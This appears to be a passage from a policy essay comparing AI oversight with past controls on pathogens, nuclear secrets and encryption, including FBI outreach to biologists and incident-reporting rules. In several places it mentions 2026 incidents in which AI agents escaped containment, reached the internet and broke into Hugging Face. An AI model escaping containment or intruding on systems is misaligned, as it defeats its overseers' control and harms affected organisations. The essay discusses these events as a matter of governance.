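In January 2003 Thomas Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University, reported that 30 vials of bacteria were missing. Dozens of FBI agents arrived. Butler signed a statement saying that he had accidentally destroyed the vials, then said that agents had pressed him to sign it. A jury acquitted him of lying to the FBI but convicted him on 47 other counts, nearly all about research contracts. Three concerned a shipment of plague samples to Tanzania. He was sentenced to two years in prison.

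Prosecutors had evidence for those charges, and a scientist should not mail plague samples without the required paperwork. But other researchers saw a man report missing vials and go to prison, mostly for other offenses. A developer whose agents have escaped might see the same risk in calling the White House or the FBI. Federal investigators looking into the escape may find contracts, marketing claims or export records that interest them more.

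The case against Steve Kurtz was harder to defend. He was an art professor in Buffalo whose work criticised the biotechnology industry. When his wife died of heart failure in May 2004, the emergency crew noticed laboratory equipment in their home and the police called the FBI. Agents in protective suits searched the house. The health authorities found nothing dangerous, and the bacteria in the house were species that schools use in lessons.

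Prosecutors still charged Kurtz and Robert Ferrell, a geneticist who had obtained bacteria for him, with mail and wire fraud. The samples had cost $256, and the charges carried up to 20 years in prison. Ferrell, who was ill, pleaded guilty to a minor offence. In April 2008 a judge dismissed the case against Kurtz, calling the indictment "insufficient on its face".

The bureau then tried a different approach. It placed a specialist in weapons of mass destruction in every field office and told these specialists to get to know local scientists. From about 2009 it helped sponsor iGEM, a student competition in synthetic biology, the design of organisms with new functions. In June 2012 it brought amateur biologists from several countries to California to meet its agents. Edward You, the agent who led much of this work, wanted scientists to know whom to call if something worried them. Federal guidance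 issued in 2010 also asked companies that make custom DNA to check suspicious orders and report them to the FBI's local specialist.

Some of the amateurs were wary because they remembered Kurtz. Sara Tocchetti and Sara Angeli Aguiton, who studied the meetings, argued in 2015 that the FBI was recruiting hobbyists to watch each other. They were partly right, and hobbyists can reasonably dislike that. But the programme cost little and punished nobody for attending. An agent who knows what a harmless home laboratory looks like is also less likely to send a team in protective suits to one.

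No one has published a count of the threats that the outreach uncovered, so its success is a matter of judgement. The equivalent for AI would be agents who know each developer's safety staff and the independent researchers who were first to find several of the 2026 incidents. These relationships should be easier to build than in biology, since most of the people work in a few cities. But Butler's case shows why a company might still hesitate to call the agents.

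### Research rules without the police

Biologists have also accepted limits that had little to do with security agencies. In 1974 leading researchers asked their colleagues to pause some experiments that moved genes between organisms. The next year they met at Asilomar, California, and agreed on precautions. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these into rules in 1976 and relaxed them as the experiments proved safer than people had feared.

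The NIH could enforce its rules because it could cut off funding. The government cannot do this to an AI developer funded by investors, although it can use its contracts to apply pressure. The scientists who began the pause in 1974 also had no shareholders and no competitor about to release a product.

Attempts to withhold results have gone less smoothly. In December 2011 a government advisory board asked two journals to leave out details of experiments that had made bird flu spread between ferrets. The board changed its mind within months after seeing revised papers, and both journals published them. By then, as with Morland's article, anyone could tell from the request that the details mattered.

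### How far do the comparisons hold?

Critics of comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons point out that a bomb is a single kind of weapon, while AI is useful almost everywhere. Hatz lists other objections: software is hard to detect, private companies do most of the work, people disagree about the risks, and the technology changes quickly. She thinks the nuclear history is still useful, because finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is a lesson too. The objections also look different when the histories of cryptography and biology are included.

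| | Nuclear weapons | Encryption | Dangerous pathogens | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a user needs besides knowledge | Plutonium or enriched uranium, and heavy industry | A computer | A sample and laboratory skill | Advanced chips, many more to train a model than to run it |
| Can it be copied? | The material cannot | Yes, at once | A sample grows | Yes, once someone has the weights |
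| Who was ahead when controls began? | The government | The NSA, but universities were catching up | Government and university laboratories | Private companies |
| Public use at that time | None | Small, mainly in banking | None | More than a billion people |

The most serious problem with the nuclear comparison is that AI models can be copied. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) notes that fission needs rare materials, while AI models spread cheaply once somebody releases the weights. Stopping a shipment of uranium can prevent a bomb from being built, but deleting a model doesn't stop anyone who has another copy. Chips are more like uranium because they are scarce, only a few companies can make the best ones, and officials can count them. Nuclear history therefore supports controls on chips much better than it supports secrecy about methods.

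Pathogens also copy themselves, but governments still tried to control them by concentrating on the few places that held the most dangerous samples and on the people who worked there. The same approach could work for closed models, whose weights sit on the servers of a handful of companies. It would stop working for any model once its weights were public.

Because private companies lead in AI, the state can do less alone. In 1946 the government owned the bomb and employed the people who understood it. In 1977 the NSA could tell which cryptography papers mattered because it had made some of the same discoveries earlier. In 2026 the NSA cannot examine an unreleased model unless the developer provides it. An agency in that position has to bargain, and the experience with cryptography suggests that explaining its reasons helps. Inman made more progress with a study group and an appeals panel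 than his staff had made with warnings about the law.

Hellman's experience also shows that bargaining is difficult when officials refuse to describe the danger that worries them. When he asked the NSA's staff which subjects he should avoid, they would not say. AI developers have a similar complaint about the unpublished framework for testing their models.

Broad restrictions on AI disrupt a huge number of users. Nuclear weapons had no customers in 1946, so secrecy inconvenienced only scientists and a few companies. Encryption had very few users in 1977 but millions by the late 1990s, and businesses that depended on it helped defeat the controls the NSA wanted. AI already has more users than encryption had then. The June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models lasted less than a month.

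But this objection applies to products. A research model still in training has no public users, so limits on how its developer tests it would take nothing away from anyone outside the company. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on models of this kind.

The AI agents also acted by themselves, which bombs and codes cannot do. A germ that escapes from a laboratory is a better comparison, because it spreads without anyone intending it and the people responsible may be the last to find out. Biologists sort microbes into four levels of danger and choose the containment before they start to grow one. Laboratories that lose or release a listed pathogen must tell the government immediately, even if nobody has fallen ill. OpenAI continued its hacking tests after staff had seen agents reach the internet, which is like a laboratory continuing an experiment with plague after noticing a broken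 seal on the door.
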